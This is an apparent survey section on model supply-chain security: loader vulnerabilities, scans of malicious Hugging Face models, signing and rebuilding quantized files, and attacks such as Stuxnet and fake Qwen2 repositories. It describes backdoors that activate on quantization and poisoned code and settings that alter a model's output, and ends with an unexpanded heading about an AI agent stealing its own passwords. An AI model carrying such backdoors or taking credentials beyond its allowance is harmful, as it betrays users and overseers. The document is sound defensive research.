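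A static scanner can find dormant code if the file contains a function on the scanner's list, even if that function never runs. A restricted loader can block the code if it needs a function the loader does not permit. Ali and Case therefore recommend combining static analysis with behaviour monitoring. For a company with a few partners, it seems sensible to start with a restricted loader, monitor the models that pass while they run, and ask the sender for a Safetensors version of any model the loader refuses.

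### Loader flaws disclosed in 2026

The software that loads a model can also have flaws. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes one in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. A malicious configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code, even if the user had left trust_remote_code off. The attack did not depend on the weights, so storing them as Safetensors would not have prevented it, and a scanner that examined only the weights would have missed it.

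The newest available version was vulnerable for 187 days, from 29 August 2025 to 4 March 2026. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, but the attack also needed an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The smaller number is probably the better guide to how many installations were at risk, although both include repeated automatic downloads. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security found that the flaw first appeared in version 4.56.0.

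Hugging Face fixed the flaw ten days after Pluto Security reported it, but users had little reason to update quickly. The release notes mentioned a security problem in one line and did not say how serious it was. The public vulnerability record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix, and press reports such as Underhill's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (2026) followed in June. By then, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

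In July, Zaban and Shani published details of similar flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and sound. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that the library has about seven million downloads a month. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so an attacker could make the library load code that it had not checked. Hugging Face moved the check to the point where the code loads.

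That fix came out on 30 April according to Zaban and Shani, or 1 May according to Mascellino. Zaban and Shani date the public record of one of the flaws to 20 May, but GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists it as 15 July. Either way, a company that waited for the record before updating would have used the faulty version for weeks after the fix came out.

Zaban and Shani also found that some parts of Transformers could run code that an attacker had changed after the user approved it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026), published in September, describes a less serious flaw in the same library, which saved a model's custom code to disk before asking for permission, though it still asked before running the code.

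Restricted loaders do not solve this problem, because they depend on the surrounding library. Kellas and colleagues assume that the library is trustworthy, and PyTorch's own restricted loader had a flaw in 2025 that let malicious files run code. Behaviour monitoring is better suited to the problem. Digregorio and colleagues built 27 test attacks on nine flaws in PyTorch and Keras, another machine-learning library. One of the flaws was not yet public. RE-MOAT detected all 27 attacks without rules written for those flaws.

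Pluto Security advises companies to load models in an isolated environment that holds no passwords and cannot connect to the internet. Malicious code could still run there, but it would have little to steal and could not send data out. The same precaution works for FMUs.

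## Studies of public model repositories and the software that uses them

A scanner's warning helps only if developers notice and act on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for software that mentions any of almost 17,000 models a scanner had flagged. Other researchers have counted how many public models need their authors' code to run and how many are malicious. Estimates of the unsafe or malicious share range from one in 27 to about one in 650,000, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

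### Where flagged models turn up

The flagged models came from a database kept by Protect AI, a security company that scans uploads to Hugging Face. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models with at least one of three problems: code that could run when the file loads, unsafe operations that could run while the model calculates, or a backdoor built into the model's structure.

Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact name of each model and downloaded every file that contained one. They then looked for packages published from the projects containing those files. On Hugging Face, they searched for models listed as based on a flagged model, and for web applications on its Spaces service that mention one.

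| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 code repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 code repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A mention in code does not show that anyone ran the model. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Only 817 of the 5,040 repositories mentioned a flagged model in Python code that was not a test. The rest mentioned flagged models only in tests, in other languages or in files that are not programs.

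*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which traces models stripped of their safety training, also indicates how much a search can overstate use. Its search of GitHub found 44,705 candidate repositories, of which 1,643 were applications that used or recommended such a model. The search included general keywords, so it probably returned more irrelevant results than a search for exact names would.

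The GitHub search can also miss real uses. It cannot find a model whose name a program assembles while running, and it does not cover private code.

### One model, from its page to its applications

Protect AI flagged a sentiment classifier, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, because loading its pickle file could run code. An account called lxyuan published the model on Hugging Face, and users have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Among flagged models that were not made for testing, it is the most widely mentioned.

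Nguyen and colleagues found the model's name in 594 places in 449 code repositories. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, an open-source program for automating office tasks, whose plug-in for Hugging Face includes the model's name. The project builds container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, from the same source code. The model's name also appears in 82 applications on Spaces. Some of these load the model directly, so its pickle file could run code on the server.

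The model also has 24 fine-tuned derivatives, with 11,925 downloads in total. Only four have switched to Safetensors, and several of the others have triggered warnings about pickle files. A derivative in pickle format is not necessarily infected, because saving a fine-tuned model normally writes a new pickle file. Malicious instructions in the original would carry over only if someone also copied the old file.

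The Activepieces example is weaker than it appears. Nguyen and colleagues describe the container images as containing the model, but the plug-in is written in TypeScript, which cannot load a Python pickle file by itself. The images probably contain the model's name and code for running it on Hugging Face's servers, rather than the model itself. If so, an attack through the pickle file would affect those servers, not the Activepieces user's computer.

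It is also unclear whether the classifier is malicious. Nguyen and colleagues describe no harmful code in it. They call the widely used flagged models "confirmed malicious artifacts" in one passage, but elsewhere say they treat flags as signs of risk, not proof of malicious intent. The flagged model with the most derivatives, YOLO11, comes from the account of its developer, Ultralytics, so the flag is more likely due to a risky file format than to an attack.

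### How programs load flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether programs check a flagged model before loading it. They analysed the 1,156 Python files in the 817 repositories as follows:

1. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same marker, so that software could find it in any file.
2. They converted each file into a graph that links its function calls, values and conditions. The links record the order in which the program runs and where each value goes.
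3. They kept the parts connected to the marker, including any function that receives the model's name.
4. For each machine-learning library, they searched for the 50 arrangements that occurred most often around the marker.

This produced 809 patterns, or 195 after removing those contained in larger ones. Most fell into four groups. Some programs pass the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model, and others store the name in a variable first. Some pass it through a function that the application's developer wrote, and others load the model only if a condition is true.

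The conditions in the patterns selected which model to load, or checked whether a saved copy already existed or whether downloading was switched on. None was a security check, although such a condition could be. Across all the patterns, Nguyen and colleagues found no program that verified the model's hash, signature or source.

The method keeps only the most frequent patterns, so it would probably miss an uncommon check. Hugging Face advises developers to request a particular version of a model by its commit hash, which identifies the exact contents of a repository. The method discards most text values from the graphs, so a program that did this would look almost the same as one that fetched the latest version. A company might also verify its models in a separate program before the application starts. The study is therefore good evidence that checks beside the loading code are rare, but not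 that nobody checks models.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared each flagged problem with the way programs load the model. They judged that 553 of the 554 loading paths they examined in five libraries matched the conditions for the flagged problem. Of these, 272 used loading functions that they say have no safeguard against malicious pickle files, and 261 omitted or disabled an available safeguard.

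These figures probably overstate the danger. The paper counts a program as unsafe if it omits the option that selects PyTorch's restricted loader, but newer versions of PyTorch use that loader by default. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2027 security conference noted that it gives no evidence that anyone could exploit the uses it identifies.

Many libraries rely on the same Hugging Face function to download models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing the scanner's warning in that function, before the download starts. A developer could then see it without visiting the model's page, and one change would reach users of several libraries.

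### Models that need their authors' code

A model in a safe format may still need Python code from its author. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), Siddiq, Romel and colleagues counted such models on five hosting sites. They included a repository if its owner had tagged it as having custom code or if it contained a Python file with a name that loading software looks for. The last three columns each show the share of these repositories in which a different code-checking tool found a possible weakness.

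| Site | Model repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% |

The five sites together have about 46,000 repositories with custom code. Some are probably duplicates, because OpenCSG added a feature in 2024 that copies repositories from other sites. On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025.

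The tools disagree so much because they check for different weaknesses. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alarms concerned assert statements, an ordinary way to check assumptions in code. Semgrep found more serious weaknesses, mostly unsafe loading of pickle files and functions that run text as code. Before using the tools, Siddiq and colleagues traced which functions could run while a model loads, reducing the number of Python files to scan from 128,487 to 67,009. A weakness in a file is not evidence that its author meant harm.

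Siddiq and colleagues also searched for known malware with YARA, a tool that matches patterns of text and bytes. On Hugging Face, 83% of the matches came from a rule that recognises JT, a file format for 3D engineering models. Many of the others came from rules that look for signs of virtual machines, which malware sometimes checks for to avoid analysis. The researchers describe these matches as malicious code in their conclusion, but in their results section they say more carefully that the matches are not clear evidence of malware. Four scanners for malware or malicious model files checked the code that could run during loading and found nothing.

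The study therefore measures how often users must trust an author's code, but not actual abuse of that trust. This matters to engineers because most of the custom-code models on ModelScope are for scientific and other specialised uses.

In October 2025, the five sites offered very different protection. Only Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution, PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm that they trusted a repository, and ModelScope warned users only after the download. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning or warnings at OpenCSG. None of the sites isolated custom code from the rest of the user's computer.

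Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about the options that permit custom code. Some developers thought that trust_remote_code only allowed the software to read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version, which determines what code the user gets but not whether it may run. Some edited the downloaded files by hand to avoid turning the option on. Editing the files would invalidate any signature from the author.

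### An early scan inside a company

The first systematic search for malicious code on Hugging Face took place at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues describe MalHug, a scanner that ran for more than three months on the company's copy of the site. It covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets.

MalHug first searched for functions that could do harm, then traced how the code used them. For example, code often reads a computer's settings, but sending them to an outside server is suspicious. The second step was necessary because one general-purpose Python function appeared 3,775 times in pickle files, and Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it.

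The scan found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 hid code in a Keras layer. One opened a connection that an attacker could use to control the user's computer. Some of the code was written by researchers as a harmless demonstration.

MalHug also checked datasets, which most model scanners ignore. At the time, a dataset on Hugging Face could include a Python script that ran automatically when a user loaded the data. Only 6,578 datasets had such a script, and nine of the scripts were malicious, a rate of one in 731 compared with one in 19,600 across all datasets. One of the nine stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. An engineering company that receives simulation results with a program for reading them should therefore check the program as well as the results.

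### Why the estimates differ

The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. It says Protect AI scanned more than four million models, but this is probably the number of scans. Nguyen and colleagues report that Protect AI ran four million scans on 1.4 million repositories, each of which can have many versions. By contrast, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports only five malicious models among all 3.27 million public repositories. The table compares these figures with three other scans and with the list that Nguyen and colleagues used.

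| Source | What it counted | What the scan covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, as reported by The Next Web | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues | About 1.4 million repositories | 1 in 27 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 16,977 flagged models | About 1.4 million repositories | 1 in 82 |
| Ali and Case | 41 malicious models | 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in six weeks of 2026 | 1 in 2,560 |
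| Digregorio and colleagues | 23 malicious files | 77,974 files from repositories last updated in 2025 | 1 in 3,390 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 91 malicious models | 705,991 models on the site in July 2024 | 1 in 7,760 |
| Düzgün | 5 malicious models | 3,273,389 repositories in November 2026 | 1 in 655,000 |

The second rate is approximate because the list dates from January 2026 and the figure of 1.4 million dates from April 2025. If Protect AI scanned more repositories between those dates, the true rate is lower.

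The largest gap is between the number of flagged models and the number of malicious ones. Ali and Case cite an earlier scan in which 84% of the flagged models were false alarms. In their own test of four static tools, described earlier, only eight of 565 flagged models were malicious. If the same share of the 16,977 were malicious, there would be about 240, or one in 5,800 repositories. This is only a rough estimate, because Protect AI's scanner may be more or less accurate than those tools, but it falls within the range found by the three scans that confirmed malicious behaviour.

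The definition of "malicious" also matters. Counting only the two models that Ali and Case call real-world malware would give one in 52,500.

The choice of uploads probably explains some of the remaining difference. Ali and Case examined new models, before Hugging Face had much time to remove the bad ones. One model that gave an attacker remote control went undetected for three days, during which users downloaded it 108 times. A scan of everything on the site on a single day would miss such a model if Hugging Face had already removed it. Zhao and colleagues' total also includes 133,058 repositories that contain no model. Leaving those out raises their rate to one in 6,300.

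Finally, a scan can find malicious code only in the formats it reads. MalHug checked pickle, Keras and TensorFlow files, and Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as safe. All five of Düzgün's malicious models were GGUF files, so MalHug would have missed them. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Düzgün's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,300 was malicious. If malicious models were as common across the whole site as Ali and Case found among new uploads, Hugging Face would have had nearly 1,300 of them. Düzgün's count of five therefore better describes GGUF than Hugging Face as a whole.

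A company that downloaded 200 models at random would have a 7.5% chance of getting at least one malicious model at Ali and Case's rate, and a 2.5% chance at Zhao and colleagues' rate. Engineers do not choose at random, and a popular model from a known developer is probably safer than an average upload.

### Private exchange between companies

None of these rates applies to a surrogate model that a supplier sends directly to a manufacturer. A supplier under contract has more to lose than an anonymous uploader, so careless or openly malicious files should be less common. But Protect AI's scanner does not check the file, and there are no other users to notice a problem. An attacker targeting one manufacturer also needs only one malicious file, however rare such files are elsewhere.

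Nguyen et al. and Siddiq et al. both caution that private collections may differ from the public ones they studied. The scans also looked for harmful code, so a surrogate trained on false stresses would pass. Ant Group's arrangement is still a useful example for engineering companies, because a company that keeps its own copies of outside models can scan each one before staff use it, and could do the same with files that suppliers send privately.

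## Tests of signing and source verification in practice

A company that signs a language model normally signs the weights at full precision. Many users instead run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Third parties often make these copies, and the original signature does not cover them. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who quantize and redistribute models now influence much of what typical users can run.

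In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (October 2026), Liu and Tsai tested whether an outsider could re-derive a quantized file from its declared inputs and so show that it came from the published weights.

### What a converted file depends on

Liu and Tsai studied GGUF files made with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for quantizing and running models. They describe the conversion as a function T that produces the quantized file Q:

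Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor (an array of weights).
- C is the calibration data, a file of statistics on which weights matter most. The converter collects them by running the model on sample text.
- M is everything else in the file, such as the template for prompts.
- E is the build environment, including the version of llama.cpp, the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

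The environment can change the output because of rounding. llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, to be multiplied by a scale shared across the block. A weight of 0.42 might be stored as 7 with a scale of 0.06. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and when two scales are almost equally good, rounding can determine which one it chooses. Some builds round once when calculating a × b + c, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. In Liu and Tsai's tests, default builds on an Apple computer and a Linux computer produced different files in three of four formats, though nobody had tampered with either.

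The third party could sign Q, but that signature would show only who made the file, and the signature on W does not cover Q. To check that Q came from W, a verifier has to convert the signed weights again and compare the hash of the result with Q's. The comparison is conclusive only if every honest conversion of the same inputs produces the same bytes.

### An audit of 198 repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no model weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each, along with its model card, the description that the publisher writes for the model's page. They call the share of files that an outsider can re-derive exactly the independent verifiability rate:

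IVR = files that an outsider can re-derive exactly / files examined

A publisher counted only if it disclosed every input, including the build environment. None of the 198 did, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the environment. Liu and Tsai therefore searched the model cards too. Nineteen cards listed the version of llama.cpp, but none listed the compiler, the type of processor or the arithmetic setting used for the conversion.

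The zero measures record-keeping, not whether the files can be rebuilt. The weights and calibration data were available for 148 repositories (75%), counting those that only link to the model they started from. This is an upper limit, because a fine-tuned model has different weights from its parent. The figure falls to 111 (56%) if the repository itself must contain the full-precision weights. A verifier can also guess the environment and check whether the hashes match, and at least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt that way.

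Better records have made exact rebuilds possible for other software. After about a decade of work, more than 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a version of Linux, rebuild exactly in the project's continuous tests.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. All four came from one publisher, who discloses the full-precision weights, the calibration data and the version of llama.cpp, which is more than most publishers disclose. They chose two files from each repository, one with roughly four bits per weight and one with eight. They compared the tensors and ignored the file headers, which can contain a file path from the publisher's computer.

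| Information used | Exact matches on x86 processors | Exact matches on Arm processors |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's files and model card | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the full recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe, with one-step arithmetic turned off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The model cards listed a standard recipe, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than that recipe specifies. A verifier can read each tensor's actual precision in the file's header. The arithmetic setting made no difference on x86 processors, where these versions of llama.cpp already rounded twice by default. On Arm processors, it produced three more matches. Two of the three files that still failed there differed from the originals only in how they stored blocks of zeros, so their weights were numerically identical.

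One file failed on both types of processor. The publisher had made it with an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts its calculations to the computer that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one.

The recipe also solved the problem in further tests. None of the publisher's 23 quantized versions of the smallest model could be rebuilt from the card alone, but all 23 could be rebuilt with the recipe. For a model from IBM, the recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363. But the same publisher had quantized these models too, so the tests do not show how often rebuilding would work for the other 60 publishers.

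Calibration data proved harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated the statistics for one model from the same weights and text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file, not just a description of how to make it.

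Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent parties would rebuild the file and post the results in a public log, so ordinary users could check the log instead of rebuilding the file themselves. Liu and Tsai also want llama.cpp to turn off one-step arithmetic by default. In their test, this raised perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference small enough to be chance. llama.cpp had not adopted the change by September 2026.

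An engineering company could ask for the same manifest when a supplier sends a quantized surrogate. An exact rebuild would expose any backdoor added during conversion, while comparing the two models' predictions on test shapes can miss one, as described earlier.

### What an exact rebuild cannot detect

A matching hash shows that the file was produced from its declared inputs, but those inputs may be malicious. A developer can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on GGUF in 2025. In this kind of attack, the signature on the weights is valid, nobody tampers with the conversion, and the rebuild reproduces the harmful file exactly.

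The person converting the model might also choose calibration data that steers the result. A manifest would record which calibration file they used, but someone would still have to judge whether it was suitable.

### Accepting small differences

A verifier who can't reproduce the environment might accept a file that is nearly the same as the rebuilt one. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two honest builds differed in 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Tampering that changed a stored number by one moved the weight about 20 times as far as a typical difference between honest builds.

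A statistical test could use that gap to detect randomly placed changes, but only if they affected more than 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on how many environments the verifier had to allow for. At the 0.2% threshold, an attacker could hide about two million changes.

Attackers are also unlikely to change weights at random. When the researchers made small changes to only the weights for one chosen word, the model's answer switched to that word in two of three trials, and the statistical test did not detect the changes. Liu and Tsai conclude that verification should depend on exact rebuilding, which would expose even a single altered weight.

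### Checking a random sample

Where exact rebuilding is possible, a verifier could save time by rebuilding only some of the file. Suppose an attacker has altered m of its N units and the verifier checks k units at random. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is about

1 − e^(−km/N).

For a 95% chance, the verifier needs

k ≈ (N/m) × ln 20 ≈ 3N/m.

If 0.2% of the units are altered, N/m is 500 and about 1,500 checks are enough, however large the file is. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million units of 256 weights each. If the attacker has altered only 100 of them, the verifier needs about 810,000 checks. If only one is altered, the verifier has to check 95% of the file.

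The chance of detecting tampering by sampling depends as much on how the changes are distributed as on how many there are. If an attacker alters 0.2% of the weights at random, about 40% of the units contain at least one altered weight, because 1 − 0.998²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.40. Checking six units would then give a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If an attacker alters only the weights for one word, a handful of units among millions change, and sampling would almost certainly miss them.

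Sampling may not save much work either. The verifier needs the signed full-precision weights for each unit in the sample. If the signature covers a single hash of the whole weights file, the verifier must download the entire file, about 14 gigabytes for a model of this size, to verify any part of it.

### Signing only part of a release

Besides its weights, a model comes with code that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and with settings files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng tested what happens when the publisher signs the weights but not these other files. They altered the code and settings of 15 models so that the two together changed the answer after the model had produced it. For safety, they made only harmless changes to the answers, such as adding a banner.

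In the main test of five models, the altered answer appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence and in 75% to 82% when only the weights were signed. The drop is odd because the attack never touched the weights. Arif and colleagues attribute all the figures below 100% to the way software displayed, read or filtered the answers. The test is therefore good evidence that partial signing does not stop such an attack, but a poor measure of how much it helps.

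Ordinary accuracy tests would probably have missed the alteration too. The score changed by less than two percentage points on six of seven benchmarks. The exception was an image-captioning test, where the added text lowered the model's score.

If the publisher signs the code, settings and weights together, and the recipient verifies all of them when running the model, any altered file fails the check. Arif and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how signatures work. The recipient must also check that the signature comes from the expected signer, and a malicious publisher can still sign a harmful release.

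The same weakness could affect a bracket surrogate. Suppose its supplier signs the weights but not the settings file that contains the yield stress. An intruder could raise that value from 903 to 1,003 megapascals, and a bracket with a peak stress of 950 megapascals would then pass even though the signature on the weights was still valid.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. Each signature covers the weights, settings and related files as a unit. But NVIDIA's guide *Security Development Lifecycle for NVIDIA AI Enterprise* describes signing the whole catalogue as an eventual goal. The guide may be older, or its goal may include models that other companies publish there.

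OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload. Authors would not have to learn new tools, but the signature would not reveal changes made before the upload.

Verification is less automatic. Nguyen and colleagues found no code that checked a signature before loading a flagged model. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models compares each downloaded file with a stored checksum, but customers must verify the signature by hand. To do so, they must find the exact version of the model, download it with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a separate tool.

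These instructions have two weaknesses. Users verify a fresh copy of the model, so they still rely on the checksums for the copy that the software runs. They also fetch the certificate from the same NVIDIA service as the model, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A company could guard against this by keeping a certificate it obtained earlier and comparing the new one with it.

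Large companies often run models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many computers. Kubernetes can refuse to start a program that lacks a valid signature, but Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that the model usually arrives after that check. KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, downloads the model as the program starts and does not verify it. An add-on from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat also distributes, can verify models, but only for programs that an administrator has marked.

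Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, and the project was still reviewing the idea in July 2026. In its strict mode, a missing signature would stop the model from starting, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. The check would also compare the model's name and, where possible, its version, so that an attacker could not substitute a different model from the same signer. Kliukovkin has not fully solved the problem of an attacker substituting an older signed version. KServe also would not repeat the check if the program restarted, so it would miss a file that someone altered in the meantime.

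Companies can avoid the gap by packaging the model in the same format as the program, which lets Kubernetes's existing checks cover both. In Kliukovkin's tests, a 140-gigabyte model packaged this way took 76 minutes to start the first time, compared with 39 minutes from ordinary storage. Later starts on the same computer took 12 seconds instead of 41 minutes because Kubernetes had kept a copy.

### How long verification takes

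Most of the work in verifying a large model is hashing it. Kliukovkin measured how much time this adds to a download.

| Method | 14 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 seconds | 2,220 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,220 seconds |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds (+7%) | 3,407 seconds (+53%) |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards meant reading the model a second time. The smaller model fitted in the computer's memory, so the second reading took only 13 seconds, at about 1 gigabyte a second. The larger one had to be read from the disk again at about 118 megabytes a second, close to the disk's limit. The 53% penalty therefore comes from a slow disk and would be smaller on a faster one. On a network that delivers several gigabytes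 a second, however, hashing during the download might slow it down. The tests did not include checking the signature itself, which takes the same time whatever the model's size.

Hashing can take longer on other equipment. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate several minutes for a typical 100-gigabyte model. Every fine-tuned or quantized version needs a new hash and signature, and a company may check dozens of versions a day. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the graphics processor that runs the model, which would also leave less opportunity to alter the model between checking and use. Part of their design depends on Intel hardware features that were not yet available.

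Gan and Ghodsi used Sentry to measure how much faster models can be hashed on graphics cards than on ordinary processors. Sentry divides a model into 8-kilobyte blocks, hashes many at once, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. With the fastest design, hashing was between 11 and 269 times as fast. The largest gain was for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For the more common SHA-256, the gain on the same graphics card was at most 30 times, because ordinary processors have special instructions for it.

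The comparison also favours Sentry because the ordinary processor hashed each model sequentially. Signing software that hashes several files in parallel would narrow the gap. The largest model tested had only 1.6 billion parameters and took at most 26 seconds to hash without Sentry, so a company that loads such a model once a day would save little time by using it.

Datasets are more awkward, because training software usually shuffles the samples and may mix data from several suppliers. Sentry hashes each sample separately and adds the results, keeping one total per supplier:

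total = h(sample 1) + h(sample 2) + … (mod q)

The total does not depend on the order of the samples, so Sentry can compare it with the supplier's signed value even after shuffling. In tests with small batches, verification on an ordinary processor took 41% of the data-processing time for an image dataset and 76% for a text dataset. Sentry reduced those shares to 13% and 5%. Increasing the number of suppliers from 1 to 128 added only 15% to the verification time.

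The total is complete only after the software has processed every sample. If the check then fails, the model may already have trained on altered data, and the company would have to discard that training run. Gan and Ghodsi also describe hashing each image's pixels but do not mention its label. If the hash leaves out labels, an intruder could change them without affecting the total. In a bracket dataset the labels are the stress results, so an engineering company would need to hash each shape together with its stresses.

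## Reported attacks on shared models and design files

Attackers have already exploited some of the gaps these tests exposed. In November 2026, for example, two accounts on Hugging Face distributed malware in quantized models, which the original developer's signature does not cover. Most of the recent reports concern trained models, but the best-documented sabotage through engineering files is much older.

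### Controller projects and AutoCAD folders

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Engineers programmed the plant's Siemens controllers with Step 7 software, which keeps the code and settings for an installation in a project folder. Stuxnet infected these folders, so an engineer who opened a colleague's project could infect their own computer. It also spread through USB drives and Windows networks, and the route it took into Natanz is not publicly known. From an engineer's computer, it altered the code in the controllers, which then ran the centrifuges at damaging speeds.

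Stuxnet replaced the component that Step 7 used to read code back from a controller, so an engineer who inspected the controller with that software would have seen nothing wrong. Some of Stuxnet's Windows drivers also carried valid signatures, made with keys apparently stolen from two hardware companies in Taiwan.

VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. By then it had been spreading for at least a year. The security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by that September, some 60% of them in Iran. Natanz is the only site known to have suffered physical damage. Judging by international inspectors' records, the plant removed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Outside analysts attribute the loss to Stuxnet, though they cannot rule out other faults.

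ACAD/Medre.A, a worm that the security company ESET described in 2012, stole designs without altering them. AutoCAD, a widely used drawing program, automatically ran certain scripts stored in the same folder as a drawing. The worm copied itself into folders that held drawings, so a company that sent a whole folder to a supplier sent the worm too. The worm then emailed copies of drawings from the supplier's computer to accounts in China.

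ESET noticed the worm because detections in Peru rose suddenly. It traced the rise to one organisation's website, which hosted an infected drawing template that companies doing business with the organisation may have had to use. ESET estimated that tens of thousands of drawings had leaked, and worked with the Chinese email providers to close the accounts. Autodesk, which makes AutoCAD, later added a setting that lets the program run scripts only from approved folders.

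In 2018 another security company, Forcepoint, reported that attackers were still sending out AutoCAD drawings with malicious scripts. Public reports of similar attacks between 2024 and 2026 are hard to find. Attackers may have lost interest, or attacks may go unreported because engineering companies exchange most of their files privately, where outside researchers cannot look for malware.

### Imitation Qwen2 models

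In autumn 2026, an attacker published malware in Hugging Face repositories disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, that Pluto Security found 31 of these repositories under seven accounts. The attacker apparently targeted owners of servers with graphics cards, which can mine cryptocurrency. The malware ran only if the user turned on trust_remote_code, the option that lets a model's own Python code run. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

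The most popular repository contained no model but had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Hugging Face's scanners missed it because they checked for known malware and risky file formats, and did not detect what the Python code would do. Pluto Security discovered the first group of repositories through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. One copy of the most popular repository was still online when Antipov's article came out.

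Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet received about $5,000, which is less than 20 cents per download. This suggests that few downloads led to a server mining for long, although the figure leaves out anything the attacker gained through remote control. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed.

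*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes an earlier use of the same disguise, a fake Qwen2 model from March that also had no real weights. By the time it was discovered, every scanner on the site had either cleared it or not yet checked it.

### An AI agent that stole its own passwords

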